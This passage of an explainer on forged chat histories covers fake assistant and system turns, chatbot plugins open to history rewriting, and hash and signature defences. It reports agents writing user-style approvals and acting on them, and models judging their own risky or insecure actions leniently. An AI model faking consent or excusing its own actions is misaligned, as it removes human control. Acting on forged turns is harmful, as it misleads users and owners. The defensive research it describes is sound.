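Suppose a user types "Assistant: I recommend jasmine tea" into a message. Segment embeddings and the Provenance-Aware Transformer both label each of those words as the user's, but would label the same words in a genuine reply as the assistant's. Each word carries its own label, however far it is from the start of the message, and the user can't change that label by rewording the message.

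The model still has to learn to use the label. As with role tags, it could rely on style instead unless its training includes examples where the label and the style conflict. Zhang and colleagues supply such examples for untrusted commands, but they don't describe any in which a user imitates the assistant.

Wu and colleagues' training examples come closer, since they include fake replies in documents. But a model passed the test if it didn't print "hacked", so it could pass by ignoring every command in the document. The researchers didn't ask the model whether it had written the fake reply.

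Labels might also help with the opposite mistake, in which a coding agent writes a line that sounds like the user and then obeys it, though nobody has tested this use either. If the agent writes "Yes, deploy it", those tokens get the assistant's label, not the user label that a real approval would get.

### An inserted turn with the assistant's label

None of these methods can detect an inserted turn if the application labels it as the assistant's, as with the typed "Tea." in the earlier example. Zhang and colleagues reserve the assistant's label for tokens that the model generated, but a message list shows only how each entry is labeled, not who wrote it. Earlier replies by a different model may get the same label.

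None of the five papers on these methods reports a test with a forged assistant turn that carries the assistant's label. Hines and colleagues tested documents, and ASIDE has no label for the assistant. The tests of segment embeddings and of Kariyappa and Suh's method end after one reply. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker controls only outside content, and the attacks they describe carry the untrusted label.

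A false label could make a forgery more effective. In the ring design, the assistant's own text ranks above the user's, so a model that follows the ranking would give more weight to an invented recommendation labeled as the assistant's than to one in a user's message. A correct label can also give copied text too much authority. If the model copies a sentence from a web page into its reply, the sentence carries the assistant's label at the next turn, because the model did generate those tokens.

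Labels could be more precise because the server that runs the model knows which tokens the sampler picked. It could use a fifth label for text that a developer typed into the assistant's slot. If the developer prefilled "I recommend" and the model continued with "jasmine tea", the two phrases would then have different labels. Zhang and colleagues say that their design allows more than four rings, although a model would need training on the new one. The server would also need a reliable record of what the model generated, since the application can change the conversation between turns.

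## Who can check the history if the model cannot?

The service that runs a model can check which replies the model generated, even if the model can't. It can keep its own copy of every reply and ignore any copy sent back to it, or it can attach a code to each reply before sending it out and check the code when the reply returns.

### Keeping the conversation on the server

Developers of chatbots on ordinary websites often do neither. When a visitor asks a question, the browser sends it to a server, which assembles the model's input. If the server stores the conversation, the visitor can only add a new message, but if the browser stores it and sends it back with each question, the visitor can also rewrite the earlier turns.

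*When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined where the 17 chatbot plugins mentioned earlier keep the conversation. Three kept it through a connection that stays open. Six stored it on a server belonging to the website, the plugin company or the model's provider. The remaining eight, the ones without protection against forgery, had the browser send back some or all of the history. These eight were on about 8,000 of the 10,417 websites in the study.

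Visitors could forge system messages as well as assistant turns in seven of the eight, and none of the eight showed any sign of a forgery in the website owner's dashboard. Kaya and colleagues found that fabricated histories made chatbots more likely to do things their owners had not intended.

The 8,000 figure overstates the number of working chatbots, because only 125 of 200 randomly chosen sites in the study had a chatbot that answered. The most widely used plugin, which accounted for about half of the affected sites, was fixed after the researchers reported the fault. The second most popular plugin remained vulnerable but began logging a warning when it detected a forgery.

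### A code for each turn

A service that lets the history leave its server can protect each reply with a message authentication code, a number computed from the text and a secret key. When the reply comes back, the service computes the code again and compares it with the original.

Here is a toy version. Give "jasmine" the number 14, "mint" 20 and "tea" 8. The chat about lemon cake is conversation 52, the reply "Jasmine tea" is message 2, and the secret key is 417. Start with the key, then take the conversation number, the message number and each word in order. At each step, multiply the total by 31, add the new number and keep the last three digits:

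417 × 31 + 52 = 12,979 → 979

979 × 31 + 2 = 30,351 → 351

351 × 31 + 14 = 10,895 → 895

895 × 31 + 8 = 27,753 → 753

The service sends out the reply with the code 753. The table shows what happens when different versions come back with that code.

| What comes back | Code the service computes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Jasmine tea", message 2 of conversation 52 | 753 | Accepted |
| "Mint tea", message 2 of conversation 52 | 939 | Rejected |
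| "Jasmine tea", message 4 of conversation 52 | 675 | Rejected |
| "Jasmine tea", message 2 of conversation 53, about curry | 544 | Rejected |

The last row is a genuine reply copied into another chat, which the code exposes as easily as any other change.

The toy code would be useless in practice because a forger could guess its three digits once in a thousand tries, and anyone who knew the method could work out that replacing "tea" with word number 9 raises the code by one. Real services use functions such as HMAC-SHA256, whose 256-bit codes change unpredictably for anyone without the key.

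Only someone who holds the secret key can check such a code. With a digital signature, the service signs with a private key and publishes a second key, which lets anyone check the signature but not create one.

### Linking the turns together

The toy code covers only the reply, so someone could change "lemon cake" to "curry" in the user's message and 753 would still be valid. Computing each code from the whole exchange and the previous code fixes this.

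Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VCT*, use this idea in a system for producing chat records that courts and auditors can check. (The name stands for Verifiable Conversation Transcript.) For each question Q and answer A, the system computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the input changes:

hₙ = Hash(hₙ₋₁ ‖ Q ‖ A ‖ model settings ‖ files ‖ time)

The sign ‖ joins the parts end to end, and hₙ₋₁ is the hash of the previous exchange. Changing the first question therefore changes every later hash. Computing a hash requires no secret key, so a forger could recompute them all. To prevent this, the user and the server both sign the final result.

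People also edit old questions and ask for new answers, which splits a conversation into branches. VCT keeps a separate chain for each branch. It then combines the last hashes of the branches in pairs and repeats this with the results until one hash is left for the conversation. It combines the conversation hashes in the same way into one hash for the whole account, which both parties sign. This structure, called a Merkle tree, keeps proofs short. In an account with 1,000 conversations, the server can prove that one of them belongs to the signed record by supplying about ten hashes.

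When a user deletes a conversation, VCT replaces the conversation's hash with a new one computed from the old hash and the time of deletion. This preserves evidence that the conversation existed, even if its text is erased. Each of the user's devices also keeps the latest signed account hash, and the devices compare these hashes. A server that showed a phone and a laptop different histories would leave two conflicting signatures as evidence.

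Xing and colleagues conclude that, if the hash function and signatures are secure, nobody can alter, remove or reorder signed exchanges unnoticed, and neither party can deny having signed them. In their prototype, the main operations took at most a few milliseconds, and the security data increased the size of 21 kilobytes of text by 0.9%.

The VCT paper states that VCT doesn't certify that an answer is correct or that a model's reasoning is faithful, and it leaves recovery from stolen keys to other work. The signatures also don't prove that the named model computed the answer or read the recorded history first, because the server supplies the answer and the user signs what arrives. A dishonest server could give the model an altered history and store the answer with the real history. An auditor with access to the model could try to reproduce the answer, since the record includes the model's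 name and sampling settings, but rounding differences might produce a different answer even if the server was honest.

### Checking the history before the model reads it

VCT is mainly useful in a dispute after a conversation. Giovanny and colleagues tested a simpler check that runs during the conversation. After each turn, the application stores a hash of the conversation. Before the next turn, it computes the hash again. If the hashes differ, it discards the changed history and restores the last clean copy.

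The paper sorts attacks by what the attacker has to change, which can be the stored history, outside material such as documents, or the user's current prompt. Its coverage theorem states that, for attacks that work through a single change, the hash check catches every change to the stored history and never flags an unchanged one, and that a separate check on each document's recorded source does the same for forged material. The theorem assumes that the attacker can't change the stored hashes and that the component that stores them is honest.

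The part about stored history follows almost directly from what a hash does. The part about documents is broader than its proof, which covers only forgeries that leave a fault in the source record. An attacker who takes over a trusted website and publishes false text there leaves no such fault. A second theorem shows that a false claim split into several harmless-looking pieces can pass all the checks. None of the 120 test conversations of this kind triggered a flag.

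For the history check, the team ran conversations of 15 turns and altered the stored history at the fifth.

| Test | Conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Stored history changed, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 126 of 126 |
| Stored history changed, GPT-5.4 Mini | 126 of 126 |
| Stored history unchanged, both models | 0 of 600 |
| Stored history and stored hash both changed | 0 of 20 |
| False claim placed in the user's current prompt | 0 of 20 |

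The two models have the same score because the check does not use the model. By comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 missed most of the altered past turns in the preference experiment. Four standard defences against prompt injection caught only 10% of history changes and wrongly flagged 35% to 50% of clean conversations.

The fourth row shows why a plain hash isn't enough if an attacker can write to where the application stores it. A code made with a secret key would solve most of this problem, as long as the key is stored elsewhere. The attacker could still restore an older version of the conversation along with its valid code, so the application also needs a protected record of which version is the latest.

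The check had a small effect on the models' answers, partly because they rarely accepted these false claims even without it. For one type of altered history, Gemini's acceptance rate fell from 3.6% of turns to 0.4%. For another, the rate for GLM-4.5-Air was 2.5% without the check and 2.7% with it.

With the check switched on, the median response took 11.6% longer on Gemini and 13.8% longer on GLM, missing the team's target of under 5%. Hashing takes microseconds, but the delays were about half a second on Gemini and three seconds on GLM, so most of the extra time probably came from something else, such as changes in how quickly the providers' servers responded.

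### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google protect

Anthropic verifies returned reasoning, as described earlier, by means of a signature. The signature covers Claude's reasoning but not the visible reply.

A fault can also make the check reject genuine reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026), responses from one cloud platform during an eight-hour period in January could cause "invalid signature" errors when developers sent them to another platform.

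On its newest models, Anthropic also checks whether the conversation before each block of reasoning has changed. Suppose Claude reasons and answers "Tea.", the user asks a follow-up question, and Claude reasons and answers again. If the developer then changes "Tea." to "Coffee." and sends the conversation back, the second block of reasoning fails the check, because it was tied to a history containing "Tea."

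This protects more than the reasoning itself, but Anthropic's rules leave some gaps. The most recent reply has no reasoning after it, so changing that reply wouldn't make any block fail its check. Outside tool use, developers may leave out all the reasoning from earlier turns, which leaves nothing to check. And if a developer inserts a fake turn before Claude's next reply, Claude's new reasoning is tied to a conversation that includes the fake, so later checks succeed as long as the fake stays in place.

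An older Anthropic guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended prefills as a "powerful technique", but Anthropic's API now rejects them for newer models. The table compares these measures with the OpenAI and Google features described earlier.

| Measure | What it protects | What it leaves unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's signature on reasoning | The reasoning | The visible reply |
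| Anthropic's check on the earlier conversation | Everything before a returned block of reasoning, from the time Claude wrote that block | The latest reply, and any history sent without reasoning |
| Anthropic's ban on prefills | The beginning of the reply Claude is about to write | Finished assistant turns earlier in the list |
| OpenAI's stored responses | Earlier turns that the developer retrieves from OpenAI's server | Assistant turns that the developer sends as ordinary messages |
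| Google's encrypted reasoning for Gemini 3 | Reasoning that developers must return during tool use | Ordinary text replies |

These measures do different jobs. OpenAI's storage, for example, can keep a website visitor, but not the developer, from rewriting earlier replies.

### Pasted text and false statements

None of these methods detects a fake turn that a user pastes into a message. The user did send the message, so a service that signs or stores it will correctly record the fake turn as part of the user's text.

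The service could search its records for the pasted words. An exact match would show that the model had once written them, but changing a single word would prevent a match. VCT is more reliable because it lets users export selected exchanges signed by both the user and the server. An application could ask for such an export instead of pasted text and check the signatures before showing the exchanges to the model.

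A valid signature also doesn't show that what a turn says is true. If a model wrongly advises steeping jasmine tea for thirty minutes, the service can sign that reply, and the signature will still be valid years later. Giovanny and colleagues make this point in their proofs under the heading "Integrity is not truth".

A model can use the result of a history check only if the application adds that result to the context, for example by writing that messages 2 and 4 match the service's records and message 6 does not. If the application verifies the history but sends the same tokens as before, the model is no better at telling a reply it generated from one a user typed. If the application restores a clean copy instead, the model reads the correct history but has no sign that anyone tampered with the submitted version. The note about the result belongs in the system message or another place users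 can't write to, because a user could type the same sentence.

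## What should a model say about a turn it may not have written?

If an application doesn't tell the model whether the conversation history passed a check, the model has only the conversation itself to go on when it answers questions about earlier turns. It can still answer truthfully if it separates what it can read from what it is guessing.

### Three truthful replies

Suppose a user writes, "Yesterday you told me to steep jasmine tea for three minutes. How long should the second cup take?" The model can't see yesterday's chat unless the application has supplied a copy or notes. Three minutes is common advice, so the model may well have given it, but the user could also have got it from a friend or a packet of tea. The model could reply, "I can't see yesterday's chat, but three minutes is fine for jasmine tea. The second cup should take about four."

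"As I told you yesterday" and "I never told you that" would both claim knowledge the model doesn't have.

Suppose an assistant turn reads "Beer with lemon cake, old bean", although the replies around it are in plain modern English. The user asks, "Why beer?" The model's input includes the assistant tags around those words and the change in style. Someone may have inserted the turn, or another model may have written it. The application may also have dropped an instruction asking for that style, or the sampler may have picked an unlikely word. The user only asked about the beer, so the model could say, "I don't see a good reason for beer. I'd have jasmine tea with lemon cake."

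If the user then asks who wrote the odd reply, the model could say, "It appears as my reply, but 'old bean' doesn't match the others. I can't tell whether somebody changed it." Quoting the phrase lets the user judge the evidence. Saying only "it doesn't sound like me" is less useful, because a model's stated reasons for this judgment can be wrong, as they were in the cache experiments on Llama.

Suppose a user asks, "Did you write all your earlier replies?" The model can see several replies under assistant tags but no record of what produced them. It can infer that it probably wrote them, because most histories are genuine. It could answer, "Probably, but I can't check. There might be a record in the service's logs."

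A model that claims to have written every word of an earlier turn could be wrong even if nobody has tampered with the chat. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) notes that coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor use methods that include summarising early turns when the context fills up. A model that reads such a summary no longer has its original reply.

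### How much a verdict is worth

Suppose 100 of every 10,000 histories contain an altered turn, and the model flags 35% of those, about as often as Claude Opus 4.5 flagged altered reasoning and openings in the preference experiment. It would then flag 35 and miss 65.

If the model never flags a genuine history, it will say "it was all me" about 9,965 histories, of which 65 are altered. The chance that a history was altered, given that answer, is 65 / 9,965, or about 0.65%. It was 1% before the user asked, so the user has learned very little.

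Suppose the model also flags 5% of genuine histories. That adds 495 false alarms to the 35 correct flags, so only 35 of the 530 histories that get a "not me" answer, or about 6.6%, were altered.

In general, if π is the share of histories that are altered, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

P(altered | "not me") = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

P(altered | "all me") = π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

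| Histories altered | Detection rate | False alarms | Chance of alteration after "not me" | Chance of alteration after "all me" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 35% | 0% | 100% | 0.65% |
| 1% | 35% | 5% | 6.6% | 0.69% |
| 1% | 9% | 0% | 100% | 0.91% |
| 50% | 35% | 5% | 87.5% | 40.6% |

The third row uses Opus 4.5's detection rate for finished past turns, the usual kind of inserted turn. At that rate, an answer of "it was all me" barely changes the odds. The last row describes a laboratory test in which half of the histories are altered. The model's "not me" answers look trustworthy in that test, but with the same error rates they would usually be wrong in ordinary use.

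The two 100% figures hold only if the model never flags a genuine turn, which no finite test can prove. A model that makes no mistakes on 650 genuine histories could still have a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%. In that case, the answer "not me" would be right only about 41% of the time.

If a forged reply matches the genuine one word for word, the model receives the same input either way, so d equals f. The chance of alteration then stays at 1% whatever the model answers.

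### Accepting a fake and disowning a real turn

A model that accepts a fake turn may defend claims it never made. Suppose a bakery's chatbot keeps its history in the visitor's browser, and a visitor adds an assistant turn offering the lemon cake at half price. If the model treats the turn as its own, it may confirm the price. If the fake turn says the cake contains no nuts, the model may repeat this to somebody with an allergy.

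Huang and colleagues came across a harmless case when they replaced a model's earlier replies with unrelated text. GPT-5.2 noticed that the text was garbage but didn't question whether it had written it. It wrote that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies" and apologised.

Denying a turn the model did write also misleads people. Suppose the model advised steeping tea for thirty minutes, and the user complains that it tasted bitter. If the model replied "I didn't write that," that would be false, and the user might start looking for tampering that never happened. The model would also avoid responsibility for bad advice. This is a particular risk because some models tend to claim good work and disown poor work, whoever produced it.

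In the figures above, a 5% false alarm rate produces about 14 wrong denials for every correct one. Disowning every flagged turn therefore makes sense only if accepting a fake does more than about 14 times as much harm as disowning a genuine turn. That is implausible for advice about tea. It could be true of an instruction to transfer money, but then the model can avoid both errors by asking for confirmation.

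### The cost of general suspicion

Warning a model about fake turns improved detection in the preference experiment, but Wang and colleagues report that it also increased false positives in unaltered conversations.

A warning can make a "not me" less informative even when it helps the model catch more fakes. In an invented example, a warning raises detection from 35% to 60% and false alarms from 5% to 10%. If 1% of 10,000 histories are altered, the warned model flags 60 altered histories and 990 genuine ones. The chance that a history is altered when the model says "not me" therefore falls from 6.6% to 5.7%.

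Ye and colleagues make a broader argument about fake reasoning. A model that can't tell it from its own reasoning has to distrust both, and they expect three costs:

- Attackers can keep rewording a fake until it no longer looks suspicious.
- The model has to spend some of its capacity on checking whether its own reasoning is legitimate.
- The model may not act on the conclusions in its reasoning, so people who read that reasoning learn less about why it acted.

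They extend the argument to user messages. An agent that defends itself by distrusting every request to upload a file will also distrust the user's real ones. The agent's judgement of what is allowed then partly replaces the user's authority.

Ye and colleagues didn't measure these drawbacks, so we don't know how large they are. A model can also have good reasons to depart from its earlier reasoning, such as finding a mistake. But the same problem applies to past turns, because a model that doubts all of them will sometimes abandon a correct answer it really gave.

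### Judging a turn by its content

Often the model doesn't need to determine who wrote a turn. If the history recommends steeping jasmine tea for thirty minutes, the model can say that this is too long. The correction is equally useful whether the model or a forger wrote the advice.

For this to work, the model has to read its earlier replies as critically as anything else. Huang and colleagues tested how much models need those replies by giving four models messages from real conversations, with either the full history or a reduced version, and having GPT-5 judge the answers. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often produced answers as good as or better than those based on the full text.

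Of the later user messages, 36.4% could stand on their own, but others depended on an earlier reply. One user asked for references and then wrote, "The second one is not working", which makes no sense without the list. To answer, the model needs the text of that reply, but it doesn't need to know who wrote it.

Keeping full earlier replies in context sometimes made later ones worse. In 150 conversations, another model judged that errors or habits from earlier replies had carried over into 104 of GPT-5.2's 729 responses. In one coding example from the study, a user who had received code for a data-analysis method called UMAP asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model kept a UMAP setting and introduced a bug when the old code was in its context, but wrote the new code correctly when it wasn't.

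Despite the paper's title, the main tests used replies stored with the conversations rather than the tested models' own. Models can therefore carry over mistakes from assistant turns they never wrote, and a forged turn would cause harm in the same way. In an additional test with the models' own replies, leaving the assistant turns out of the history often worked about as well as keeping them.

Huang and colleagues also took the 96 cases of the three most common types and replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. All the carried-over problems disappeared, so context length alone didn't cause them. But the replacements were random Wikipedia passages or, for the coding cases, random Python snippets, which were very unlikely to contain something like the UMAP setting. To find out whether models give extra weight to text in the assistant's slot, researchers have to compare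 the same text in that slot and elsewhere.

### Leniency towards the assistant's slot

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues made nearly that comparison in *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026). They asked models to rate the safety or correctness of an action, such as a code change. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user's message in a new chat. In the other conditions, it appeared in an earlier assistant turn, or the model produced and rated it in the same reply.

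Models often rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared to be their own. In one email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Shifts toward stricter ratings were five to ten times less common than shifts toward lenient ones. In a code review test, models were five times as likely to approve an insecure change when it appeared to be their own.

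In the baseline, correctness ratings separated working code from failing code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. When a model rated its own code, AUROC fell to 0.92 if the code was in the previous turn and to 0.89 if the rating came in the same reply. The bias lowered AUROC largely by raising ratings for incorrect code. Letting a model reason more didn't consistently help.

For code by another model, AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the code was placed in the assistant's turn. Khullar and colleagues infer that models recognise their own answers in some way. Models may still be unable to report having written those answers, since a model's reaction to text and its judgement about who wrote it can depend on different mechanisms. In some computer-use tests, the bias also appeared for actions the model hadn't produced, so a fake turn can still benefit from it.

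The computer-use results exclude cases in which a model refused to accept that it had taken a harmful action, so they measure leniency only in cases where the model accepted the history. The tests were also short, and the effect could differ in an agent that works for hours.

When the action was in a user's message, adding "you wrote this" or "another model wrote this" had little effect, typically moving the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. The team didn't try such statements on text in the assistant's slot, so we don't know whether an instruction to ignore authorship would remove the bias there. Before relying on an earlier answer, an application can avoid the bias by copying that answer into a new chat, along with the facts needed to judge it, and asking for a judgement.

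### Consent, promises and completed actions

When the meaning of a turn depends on who wrote it, a model has to consider the author as well as the content. "Yes, delete them" is consent only if the user wrote it. Coding agents have reportedly written approvals in the user's voice and then acted on them. An agent should therefore look for approval in a real user message and ask again if it is unsure.

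Whether a promise counts also depends on who made it. If the bakery's chatbot offered the half-price cake, the bakery may have to decide whether to honour the offer, even if it has since switched to another model. But the bakery promised nothing if a visitor typed the offer into the history. The current model can't tell which happened by judging whether the sentence sounds like its own. It could say, "The chat shows a half-price offer, but I can't confirm it. Please ask the staff to check."

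When an earlier turn reports an action, checking outside evidence is usually better than judging who wrote the turn. If the history contains "I've booked a table for four", an agent with access to the booking system should look for the booking, which may or may not exist regardless of who wrote the turn.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

A model that may not have written an earlier turn could say, "I can't check who wrote that reply." This would fit well with the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how it wants its models to behave. The revision of 29 October 2026, which OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organises the guidance around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does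 and is uncertain about.

The revision also has a subsection called "consider context carefully", on how the model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people want. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how to handle false or unsupported premises. That guidance is relevant when a user says "You told me yesterday", because this premise is often unsupported.

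In an earlier version of its Model Spec, which Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, OpenAI told models to assume by default that text in quotation marks, file attachments and tool outputs contains untrusted data. Models had to treat any instructions in that data as information, unless unquoted text explicitly told them otherwise. This rule would cover a pasted turn in quotation marks, but it concerns whether to obey the text, not who wrote it.

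Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the October revision similar in outlook to the old Spec. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully reflect the update.

Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its general-access Claude models. Anthropic says its central aim is to make Claude "a good, wise, and virtuous agent". Supplementary guidelines cover specific matters such as jailbreaks and tool integrations. They often contain knowledge or context Claude lacks by default, which could include how a particular application stores its history.

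Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) also describes Claude as drawing on human concepts by default, because of the role human text plays in its training. Remembering what one said is such a concept, and it can mislead here. A person who says "I remember telling you that" usually has a memory separate from any transcript, but a model that writes the same sentence may have only the transcript.
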